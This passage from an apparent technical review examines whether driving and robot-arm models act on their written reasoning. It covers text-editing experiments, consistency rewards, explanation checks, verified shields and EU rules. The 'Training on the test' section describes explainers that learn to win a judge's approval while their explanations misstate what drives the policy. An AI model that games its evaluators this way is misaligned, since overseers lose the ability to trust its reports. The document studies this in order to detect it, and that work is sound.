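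|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. Some of these errors may come from the measure, since a car that moves slightly right within its lane on a left-hand bend ends up to the left of where it was heading. But bends should affect both groups, and the typical endpoints were 1 cm apart, which suggests that the stated direction made little difference.

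Mayumu and colleagues reported that Alpamayo-R1's actions always matched its reasoning when it wrote that it would "nudge" sideways. Their paper gives no separate rule for checking a nudge, so the software may have counted movement in either direction as a match.

AutoVLA's high score is also less impressive than it looks, because the model receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn without either influencing the other.

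### Editing the reasoning

The direct test for causation holds the scene fixed and replaces the text before the model produces its trajectory. Manalu and colleagues tried five replacements:

- a rewrite of the decision by a language model, such as "nudge right" changed to "nudge left";
- a standard sentence that contradicts the decision;
- a decision taken from another scene;
- a row of dots of the same length;
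- no text at all.

The tester then measures how far the trajectory moved. If the original points are w₁, …, w_H and the new ones w′₁, …, w′_H, the average displacement is

D = (1/H) Σ ‖wᵢ − w′ᵢ‖.

Some movement may come from the change of wording alone. The tester therefore also inserts a paraphrase with the same meaning, measures the displacement it causes, and subtracts it:

effect of the edit = D(edited text) − D(paraphrase).

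Suppose the original text is "The vehicle ahead is close, so brake." If replacing it with the paraphrase "Brake, because the car in front is near" moves the trajectory by 0.3 m, and replacing it with "The road is clear, so continue" moves it by 1.5 m, the change in meaning accounts for 1.2 m. Reinserting the original text unchanged is also important, because any movement then comes from the editing procedure itself.

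These are the average effects, in metres, that Manalu and colleagues found. The last column gives the displacement when they blanked the cameras, which they used for comparison.

| Model and data | Decision rewritten | Standard contradiction | Decision from another scene | Dots | No text | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
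| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. For Alpamayo-1.5, all three changes of meaning moved the trajectory, but removing the text had little effect. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one kind of contradiction, and it isn't clear why.

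Edits that changed the meaning had at most 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak.

The camera yardstick is hard to interpret. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 40 m in four seconds, or 20 m if it brakes steadily to a stop, so following "continue" instead of "stop" would move the endpoint by 20 m. Following "nudge left" instead of "nudge right" might move it by only a metre. An average of 0.64 m could therefore mean that the controller followed the new text almost completely in some scenes and not at all in others. It would help to compare the displacement after each edit with the displacement expected if the controller fully followed the new text. The average also doesn't show whether the trajectory moved in the direction the new text called for.

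Nguyen and colleagues had ORION drive along an empty city street and replaced its reasoning at each step. They measured the direction of the effect by recording whether the inserted text lengthened or shortened the planned path.

| Text inserted into ORION | Average change in distance planned over 3 s |
|---|---|
| Text the model had once written before braking | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
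| The word "depicts" repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| "Slow down and stop" for a pedestrian in the lane | +0.19 m |
| "Slow down and stop" for a red light | +0.22 m |

So the text affects ORION's driving, but apparently not through its meaning. Telling the model to stop made it plan to go further, and a nonsense text slowed it more than a coherent one. Even the text from before the braking had recommended keeping the same speed. A tester who had only deleted the reasoning and seen the trajectory change might have concluded that ORION was acting on its stated reasons.

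This also explains how ORION could have the best match between text and action. The same images influence both its text and its actions, much as the crossing caused pedestrians and braking to coincide in the log.

Alpamayo-1.5's planned path depended on the meaning of the inserted text. On the same street, text about stopping for a pedestrian shortened its planned path over two seconds by 0.35 m, text about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 m, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the researchers inserted the text about the stopped car at every step, the controlled car was 20.1 m behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

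They then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. With its own reasoning, the car always stopped. With the inserted text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. The text evidently has more influence when the visual evidence is less prominent. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a robot arm. The arm's actions depended on which object the text named, mostly in tasks where language alone sets the goal.

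A small effect from editing the text is weak evidence that the text plays no part in normal driving. When the images and the text both indicate that the car should brake, either one may be enough to make the controller brake, in which case editing the text alone will change nothing. Testers can check for this by obscuring the relevant part of the image and repeating the edit.

### Removing the object and rerunning the model

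A tester can also remove the object that the reasoning cites and let the model write new reasoning and a new trajectory. This tests whether the object matters, but it can't show whether the text carried the object's influence to the action. Compare a model whose text governs its driving with one whose text only accompanies it:

| Images | Text | If the text governs | If the text only accompanies |
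|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the road | "Pedestrian ahead, so brake" | Brake | Brake |
| Empty road | "Road clear, so continue" | Continue | Continue |
| Pedestrian in the road | "Road clear, so continue" | Continue | Brake |
| Empty road | "Pedestrian ahead, so brake" | Brake | Continue |

Removing the pedestrian and rerunning the model gives the top two rows, in which the models behave identically. Telling the models apart requires an edit that creates a mismatch between the images and the text.

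Manalu and colleagues edited PhysicalAI-AV images to remove objects that the models had cited in their reasoning, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. They removed 157 objects cited by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The new reasoning never described the missing object as present, so the references to objects depended on the images. But the new trajectory didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from nudging right for a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its trajectory stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how many such cases they found, and they didn't remove uncited objects for comparison.

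Mayumu and colleagues changed the images more crudely, by blurring them and covering 10% of the front camera's view. Both the text and the trajectory changed in 83.4% of 265 cases, which they classify as faithful. In another 14.3%, only the trajectory changed. However, changing the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, had already produced different text in 88 of the 100 clips. Without a comparison in which only the seed changes, we can't tell how much of the response came from the image changes. Even when both outputs change, the new text may not match the new trajectory.

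### Rewarding consistent reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* tries to improve the reasoning during training. Its driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a choice of manoeuvre, and then produces a trajectory. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five pairs for consistency:

- the images and the description;
- the description and the justification;
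- the justification and the manoeuvre;
- the manoeuvre and the trajectory;
- the justification and the trajectory.

Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from. On 100 of them, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels on new examples with an average accuracy of 87%.

The researchers then trained the driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, with a reward that combined trajectory accuracy, correct formatting and Pinocchio's estimated probabilities of consistency. They tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. An output counted as consistent only if it passed all five checks.

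| Training | Judged consistent | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Rewarded for trajectory accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Also rewarded for reasoning like the expert examples | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Also rewarded by Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The paper reports that trajectory error rose by about 5%, but its own figures show increases of 3.7% in Germany and 3.0% on held-out American scenes, compared with the accuracy reward alone. The gain of 18 percentage points in consistency is large relative to the increase in error, but the simpler reward for imitating expert reasoning also produced most of that gain.

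The gain is hard to interpret. Gemini both supplied the labels for the reward and graded the final results, so the driving model may have learned to produce outputs that Gemini tends to rate highly. The human annotators checked labels collected before this training, not the outputs it produced. Consistency also rose by 16 points when the reward covered only trajectory accuracy, perhaps because a car that drives more sensibly more often does what a sensible text describes.

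Like Parcalabescu and Frank, the paper treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. But consistency is necessary only if the model makes no mistakes. If a model misreads a blocked road, writes "the road is clear" and drives on because it wrote that, its explanation is faithful, since the text caused the action, but still fails the check against the images.

The paper also tests whether consistency helps in rare situations, by adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The Pinocchio-trained model's text and trajectory both responded appropriately, and matched each other, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is five scenes against three, as judged by Gemini. The Pinocchio-trained model's trajectory responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its reasoning did so in only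 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted to something that the reasoning did not adequately account for.

### How far the findings agree

The evidence on ORION is the most consistent. Manalu et al. and Nguyen et al. used different data and edits, and both found that the presence and form of ORION's text mattered more than its meaning. Both also found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to meaning more than Alpamayo-R1 does, but Manalu et al. call Alpamayo-1.5's response weak, while Nguyen et al. call it strong.

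Part of that disagreement comes from how the two studies measured the effect. Manalu and colleagues compared single predictions, while Nguyen and colleagues also let the car keep driving with the same inserted text, and differences of a few tenths of a metre per prediction grew to 20 m. The simulated images were also unlike the real footage the Alpamayo models were trained on. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to weaken the models' use of vision, and they treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

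CausalDriveBench reports an apparently contrary result from a single scene, in which reasoning that called for incompatible actions did not change Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory. One scene can't show how the model behaves in general, since Nguyen and colleagues also found no effect when a car blocked the lane.

Editing Alpamayo-1.5's text changes its trajectory, but the direction stated in the text doesn't predict which way the trajectory goes. The text may influence speed more than steering. Manalu and colleagues' edits changed speed, steering or both, and their averages don't separate the two.

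It is also uncertain why Alpamayo-1.5 responds more than its predecessor. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning aimed at bringing reasoning and action together. But they also say the newer model has a stronger language and vision component and more training data. Manalu and colleagues, however, say the two models differ only in their final stage of training.

The studies rely on language models to different degrees. Pinocchio's results depend on a language model at every stage. To compare text with action in CARLA, three language models labelled the text and voted, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on 200 samples. Mayumu and colleagues used keywords, which avoids the biases of a language model judge but misses anything phrased unexpectedly.

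The editing experiments depend least on such judgments because they measure distances between trajectories. But a language model wrote Manalu and colleagues' paraphrases and some of their edits. If a paraphrase accidentally changed the meaning, it would shift the trajectory more, and subtracting that shift would understate the effect of the real edit.

### Matching text, causal text and complete text

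Mayumu and colleagues propose a mathematical condition for faithfulness that shows how easily a match and a cause get confused. They write that a perfectly faithful model satisfies

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0,

where R is the reasoning, T the trajectory and X the input. The quantity I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the trajectory to someone who already knows the input. But a model whose trajectory ignores its text can satisfy this condition perfectly. Suppose instead that a model writes "brake" half the time and "continue" half the time in the same scene, and always does what it wrote. Its text completely governs its action, yet I is 1 bit, so the condition would count it as unfaithful.

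Even when an edit changes the action, the stated reason may be false, because the edits in these experiments usually changed the decision and the reason together. Nguyen and colleagues used two texts for Alpamayo that began with "Stop", one for a pedestrian and the other for a car, and they had nearly the same effect. The trajectory may have depended only on the word "Stop".

Alpamayo's sentences typically give the decision before the reason, as in "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps." The reason may therefore be a post hoc explanation of the decision the model has just written, even though the whole sentence comes before the action.

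To test the stated reason, a tester can keep the decision and change only the reason that follows it. If the braking car produces the same trajectory after "Brake for the pedestrian" and "Brake because the gap is 2.5 seconds", the trajectory doesn't depend on which reason the text gives. The tester must then remove the pedestrian and let the model write again to find out what led it to write "Brake". If the model still writes "Brake" and now cites the gap, the pedestrian wasn't necessary for the decision.

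The text can also omit causes that affect the trajectory directly. A car's controller might brake partly because it wrote "Brake for the pedestrian" and partly because its recent speed readings were falling. Deleting the sentence would weaken the braking, which proves the sentence had an effect, but only changing the speed readings would reveal the omitted cause.

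## Using the checks on a safety-critical system

When a car is following another with a time gap of 2.5 s, nobody has time to read an explanation of why it is braking, check the explanation and act on it. Explanations are more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to leave the automation on for the rest of a trip, approve a new version of the controller, or take a fleet off the road after an accident. The time available for each decision determines which checks can be used in making it.

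### From development to incident review

The times below are rough guides for a single explanation.

| Check | Access needed | Time | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare quoted values with the measurements | Text and current state | Milliseconds | Every stage, including live operation |
| Look for contradictions in the wording | Text | Seconds, if a language model parses it | Every stage, for slower decisions |
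| Change the stated cause and query the policy | A copy of the policy | About as long as one decision by the controller | Every stage |
| Score the stated rule on a log | Recorded states and actions | Seconds to minutes | Development, approval |
| Test whether readers predict better | A copy of the policy and several predictors | Minutes with models, days with people | Approval |
| Check claims about danger | An exact model | Seconds to hours, but possible in advance | Development, approval |
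| Rerun whole scenes | A simulator | Minutes to hours | Approval, incident review |

Querying the policy requires more access than reading a log, but it is fast. If a controller makes ten decisions a second, checking whether it would have braked with the kerb empty takes about a tenth of a second. This assumes the state is a list of measurements, because removing a pedestrian convincingly from a camera image takes longer. The query should go to a copy of the controller that isn't connected to the brakes.

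During development, engineers can run every check and fix what fails. For approval, they should freeze the policy, the explainer and its prompt, since a change to any of them can invalidate earlier results. An outside assessor also needs permission to query the policy and, ideally, access to a simulator. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a candidate simulator for air traffic control, a simulated copy of London's area control centre that draws on data from over 20 million flights. Its developers have used it to train and evaluate controllers.

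Incident investigators have plenty of time but depend on what the system recorded. A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, calls for recording enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident and the system's interactions with its user. To rerun a decision, an investigator may also need the exact version of the policy, its internal memory and the random seed. The record should include the explanation the operator saw, because it may have affected what the operator did.

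### A workable order

Checks that are easy to run are good at rejecting explanations but provide little support for the ones that pass. It makes sense to run them first and use the more resource-intensive checks only on the explanations that remain.

1. Set aside text without a testable claim, and compare each quoted value with the measurement.
2. Look for contradictions.
3. Change the stated cause and query the policy, then do the same with an uncited feature. If the action stays the same, look for a second sufficient cause before rejecting the explanation.
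4. Score the stated rule on the log, next to the score from always predicting the most common action.
5. Test whether several predictors do better with the explanation, including in states where rival explanations predict different actions.
6. Check claims about danger against an exact model of at least part of the environment.
7. Rerun whole scenes in a simulator to test claims about how the situation developed.

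The explanation "Because of the pedestrian" passes steps 1 and 2 but fails step 3. Some explanations can skip steps. For example, "The gap was below 3 seconds" contains no claim about danger, so step 6 does not apply.

### When a check fails

When an explanation fails a check, the simplest response is to withhold it and show only the measured facts, such as "Braking. Gap 2.5 s. Light green." This is also a sensible default when a check doesn't finish in time. The display should always list the same measurements in the same order. If "pedestrian at kerb" appeared only sometimes, an operator could easily take it as the reason for braking.

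A person should review contradictions, because the fault may be in the controller and not the explainer. They should also review a rise in the share of failed explanations, and true explanations that reveal something alarming, such as a policy that ignores pedestrians.

EASA's concept paper also proposes that a system monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions for which its developers have guaranteed its performance. Outside those conditions, the explainer's earlier test results are weak evidence of its reliability, so the display should go back to showing measured facts. None of this should delay the controller, which has to brake whether or not an explanation is ready.

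### Choosing an action that fits the text

Another approach is to make the action match the text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, worked with a simulated robot arm whose model writes a plan, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", before it moves. Sometimes the plan was right but the arm picked up the cream cheese. Their method runs after each new plan:

1. The model generates ten candidate sequences of movements.
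2. Each sequence runs in its own copy of the simulated environment until the model would stop to plan again.
3. GPT-4o receives the plan, an image of the starting scene and images of the outcome, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the plan.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

With the largest training set, the share of successful attempts rose in every new condition:

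| Condition | Plan-writing model alone | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions reworded | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned tasks | 38% | 53% |

On familiar tasks, the printed averages imply a gain of 8 points with this training set, but the results for the ten individual tasks give 5.6. The gain on new combinations depended on the training data. It was 3 points with a medium-sized set, but with the smallest set success fell from 18% to 16%. The selector can only choose among the movements the model proposes.

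Computation averaged 347 milliseconds per step with ten candidates and 147 milliseconds with one. That average doesn't show the wait for GPT-4o, which takes 7 to 10 seconds to answer each query. This delay is acceptable in a simulated kitchen but too long for a car with a 2.5-second gap.

The predicted outcomes were also unrealistically accurate. After GPT-4o accepted a sequence, the software set every copy of the environment to the end state of that simulation, so the prediction always matched the outcome exactly. Wu and colleagues suggest that a real robot could use a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, either of which would sometimes be wrong.

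They describe the mismatch between plan and outcome as a lack of faithfulness, but their method changes the action to fit the text rather than testing whether the text is true of the action. The plan becomes a cause of the action, because a different plan would lead GPT-4o to accept a different sequence. But a bad plan gains the same influence. If a car's plan were "the road is clear, so continue" with a pedestrian ahead, the selector would favour movements that keep the car going.

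The stated reason remains untested too. GPT-4o judges only the outcome, so it could accept the same movement whether the reason given was "brake for the pedestrian" or "brake because the gap is short". Comparing this robot's text with its actions also partly measures the selector, so testers should switch the selector off to find out how well the model follows its own plans.

### What 300 clean tests show

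Suppose an explainer gives a false reason in a share p of situations. The probability that n independent tests find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, the bound is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, 300 tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. With no failures, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%.

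The calculation also assumes that the check catches every false explanation. If the check catches only 66% of them, as the graders in Belouadah and colleagues' study did, 300 passes would put the bound at about 1.5%.

**Independent tests.** Consecutive camera frames are not independent tests. If 300 frames come from ten drives, and the explainer is either right throughout a drive or wrong throughout it, the tester has only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26%.

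The bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tested ones. If a child runs into the road in 1 of every 1,000 situations, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including no such case. An explainer that is wrong in every such case could easily pass the test.

Rare hazards need their own tests. A tester could create 300 varied scenes in which a child runs into the road. If the explainer failed in none of them, the tester could put an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate in such scenes. The report should list these results separately, because an average over all driving would hide them. If such scenes made up 0.1% of driving, an explainer that failed in all of them and nowhere else would have an overall failure rate of only 0.1%.

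### Checks that share an error

Passing two checks is less reassuring if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose a tester plants 100 false explanations and each check catches 90. If the checks' errors were independent, about one false explanation would pass both. But if both checks use a simulator that draws pedestrians badly, and this flaw makes both miss the same five explanations, at least five will pass both.

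Using the same model as the judge in both checks has the same effect. If GPT-4o both looks for contradictions and predicts the controller's actions, it may misread the same phrase both times, even with different prompts. Gemini's double role in the Pinocchio study is an example.

Planting false explanations is a good way to measure how often the checks miss the same errors, provided the planted explanations are varied and resemble the explainer's real mistakes. To reduce this overlap, the tester can combine checks that fail for different reasons. A program can compare numbers, the tester can query the real policy without a traffic simulator, and a few runs on a closed track can expose errors in the simulator. It also helps to have people grade a random sample, as long as they don't see the judge model's verdicts first.

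### Training on the test

Developers may train an explainer on the score that an assessor will later use to approve it. This will probably raise the score, but the explainer may have learned to produce explanations that the judge scores highly, even if they don't describe what drives the policy. Karvonen and colleagues' trained explanations misled strong predictors, which suggests that training can make explanations more specific without making them more reliable.

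Selecting explanations that pass a check can cause the same problem without any training. Suppose a runtime check catches 90% of false explanations, and the software requests another explanation whenever one fails. If the explainer keeps producing false explanations and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 65%. The system should limit the number of attempts and record the failures.

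Developers who compare many versions of an explainer face a similar risk. Suppose 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 1%, and each is run on a fresh set of 300 tests. There is a 63% chance that at least one version passes every test. If developers choose a version because it passed every test, that result is poor evidence that its true failure rate is below 1%.

Approval should depend on held-out tests, which developers don't use for training or for choosing between versions. Testing in new states isn't enough, because an explainer that has learned to get high scores from a particular judge will probably get them in new states too, even if its explanations are unfaithful. The final test should also include a judge or predictor from another model family and at least one kind of check not used in training. Someone other than the developer should keep these tests. If the developer sees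 the results and revises the explainer, the next approval needs new tests.

### Whether operators rely on fluent explanations too much

There is good reason to worry that people will over-rely on explanations, acting on them even when they are wrong, but there is little direct evidence of this. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, but it gives no measurements.

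The closest evidence comes from studies of people who were not operating a system. In Zhang and colleagues' rescue study, people often missed false statements, and in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, a misleading explanation increased trust. Neither study measured what a trained operator does when a live system goes wrong.

Asking operators how much they trust the system won't establish whether the explanations are faithful. EASA's concept paper notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust. It also lists other influences on trust, including the operator's experience and whether the system behaves as expected.

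A better test would put operators in a simulator and show them true explanations in some scenes, false explanations in others, and only measured facts in the rest. The tester would count how often the operators intervene when they should. If they do worse with false explanations than with measured facts alone, they are relying on the text too much. The scenes should have realistic time limits, since an operator with a minute to think may catch errors that one with five seconds would miss.

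### Reading the explanation from a verified shield

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by explaining a part of the system whose rules they can read. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) explain a shield, which is software that blocks a policy's unsafe actions and lets the policy choose among the rest.

The shield needs a model of the environment with transition probabilities and a definition of what counts as unsafe. Software computes the danger D(s) of each state as in the exact-model checks, but only over a chosen number of steps. The risk of an action is the average danger of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold ε. In a safe state every action meets the threshold, and in a critical state only some do. In a dangerous state none do, so the shield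 allows only the least risky action. In an unsafe state the violation has already happened.

Rieder and colleagues explain the shield's decisions in three stages. In one example, an agent is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7.

- A decision tree classifies the state. It is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m.
- A smaller tree for that group of states lists the allowed actions. Only braking is safe, because the distance is below 5 m.
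- A tree of possible futures shows what would follow a blocked action. Keeping the same speed takes the agent to position 5, where even braking can't prevent a collision.

When outcomes are uncertain, the software adds the most probable unsafe futures to this last tree until their total probability exceeds a threshold, ε. On a slippery grid with ε = 0.075, the futures shown for one blocked move had a combined probability of 0.08.

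The decision trees agree with the shield in every state of the model, so their rule fidelity is 100% by construction and does not have to be estimated from a sample. They are also much smaller than the shield. For a three-lane highway with variable speed, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, and a single tree covering the whole table had 555 nodes. The tree that classifies states had 57 nodes, and the trees that list allowed actions averaged 45. Across the highway scenarios, computing the shield took 0.1 to 50 seconds on a laptop, and learning the trees took 1.3 to 17.4 seconds. The software builds the more detailed trees while the system is running, but engineers could prepare the trees of allowed actions in advance, because each covers a fixed group of states.

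This approach explains which actions the shield allowed, but not why the policy chose one of them. If the shield allows only "brake", the explanation fully accounts for the braking. If it also allows "continue" and the car brakes, a passenger can't learn from the explanation whether the car braked because of a pedestrian.

Like the exact-model checks, the approach needs a model that is accurate and small enough to analyse. The trees are small partly because users can supply helpful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and did not test whether people understand the trees. They plan to explore generative AI to make the explanations accessible to non-specialists. A language model could introduce errors, though a tester could catch many of them by comparing its sentences with the tree. Using fixed templates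 instead of a language model would avoid the problem.

### What the rules require

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to explanations. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

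*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I. The amendments do not change other dates, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear because it depends on a high-risk classification, and the rules for that classification have also been postponed until then.

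Many controllers fall outside these articles. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few other articles apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and civil aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Articles 13 and 14 cover a controller that serves as a safety component in a public water supply, but Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure. A regulator could object to a false explanation under Article 13 because it would hardly help anyone interpret an output, but none of the three articles prescribes a test for faithfulness.

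In aviation, EASA's concept paper proposes that developers document their explanation methods and show how confident the system is in its output. It says a good explanation for users should be understandable, relevant, timely, valid and at the right level of abstraction. Of these attributes, validity comes closest to faithfulness. EASA does not present the paper as definitive guidance. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a draft successor that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules. Until such proposals become law, neither the AI Act nor EASA's guidance requires developers to test whether an explanation is faithful.
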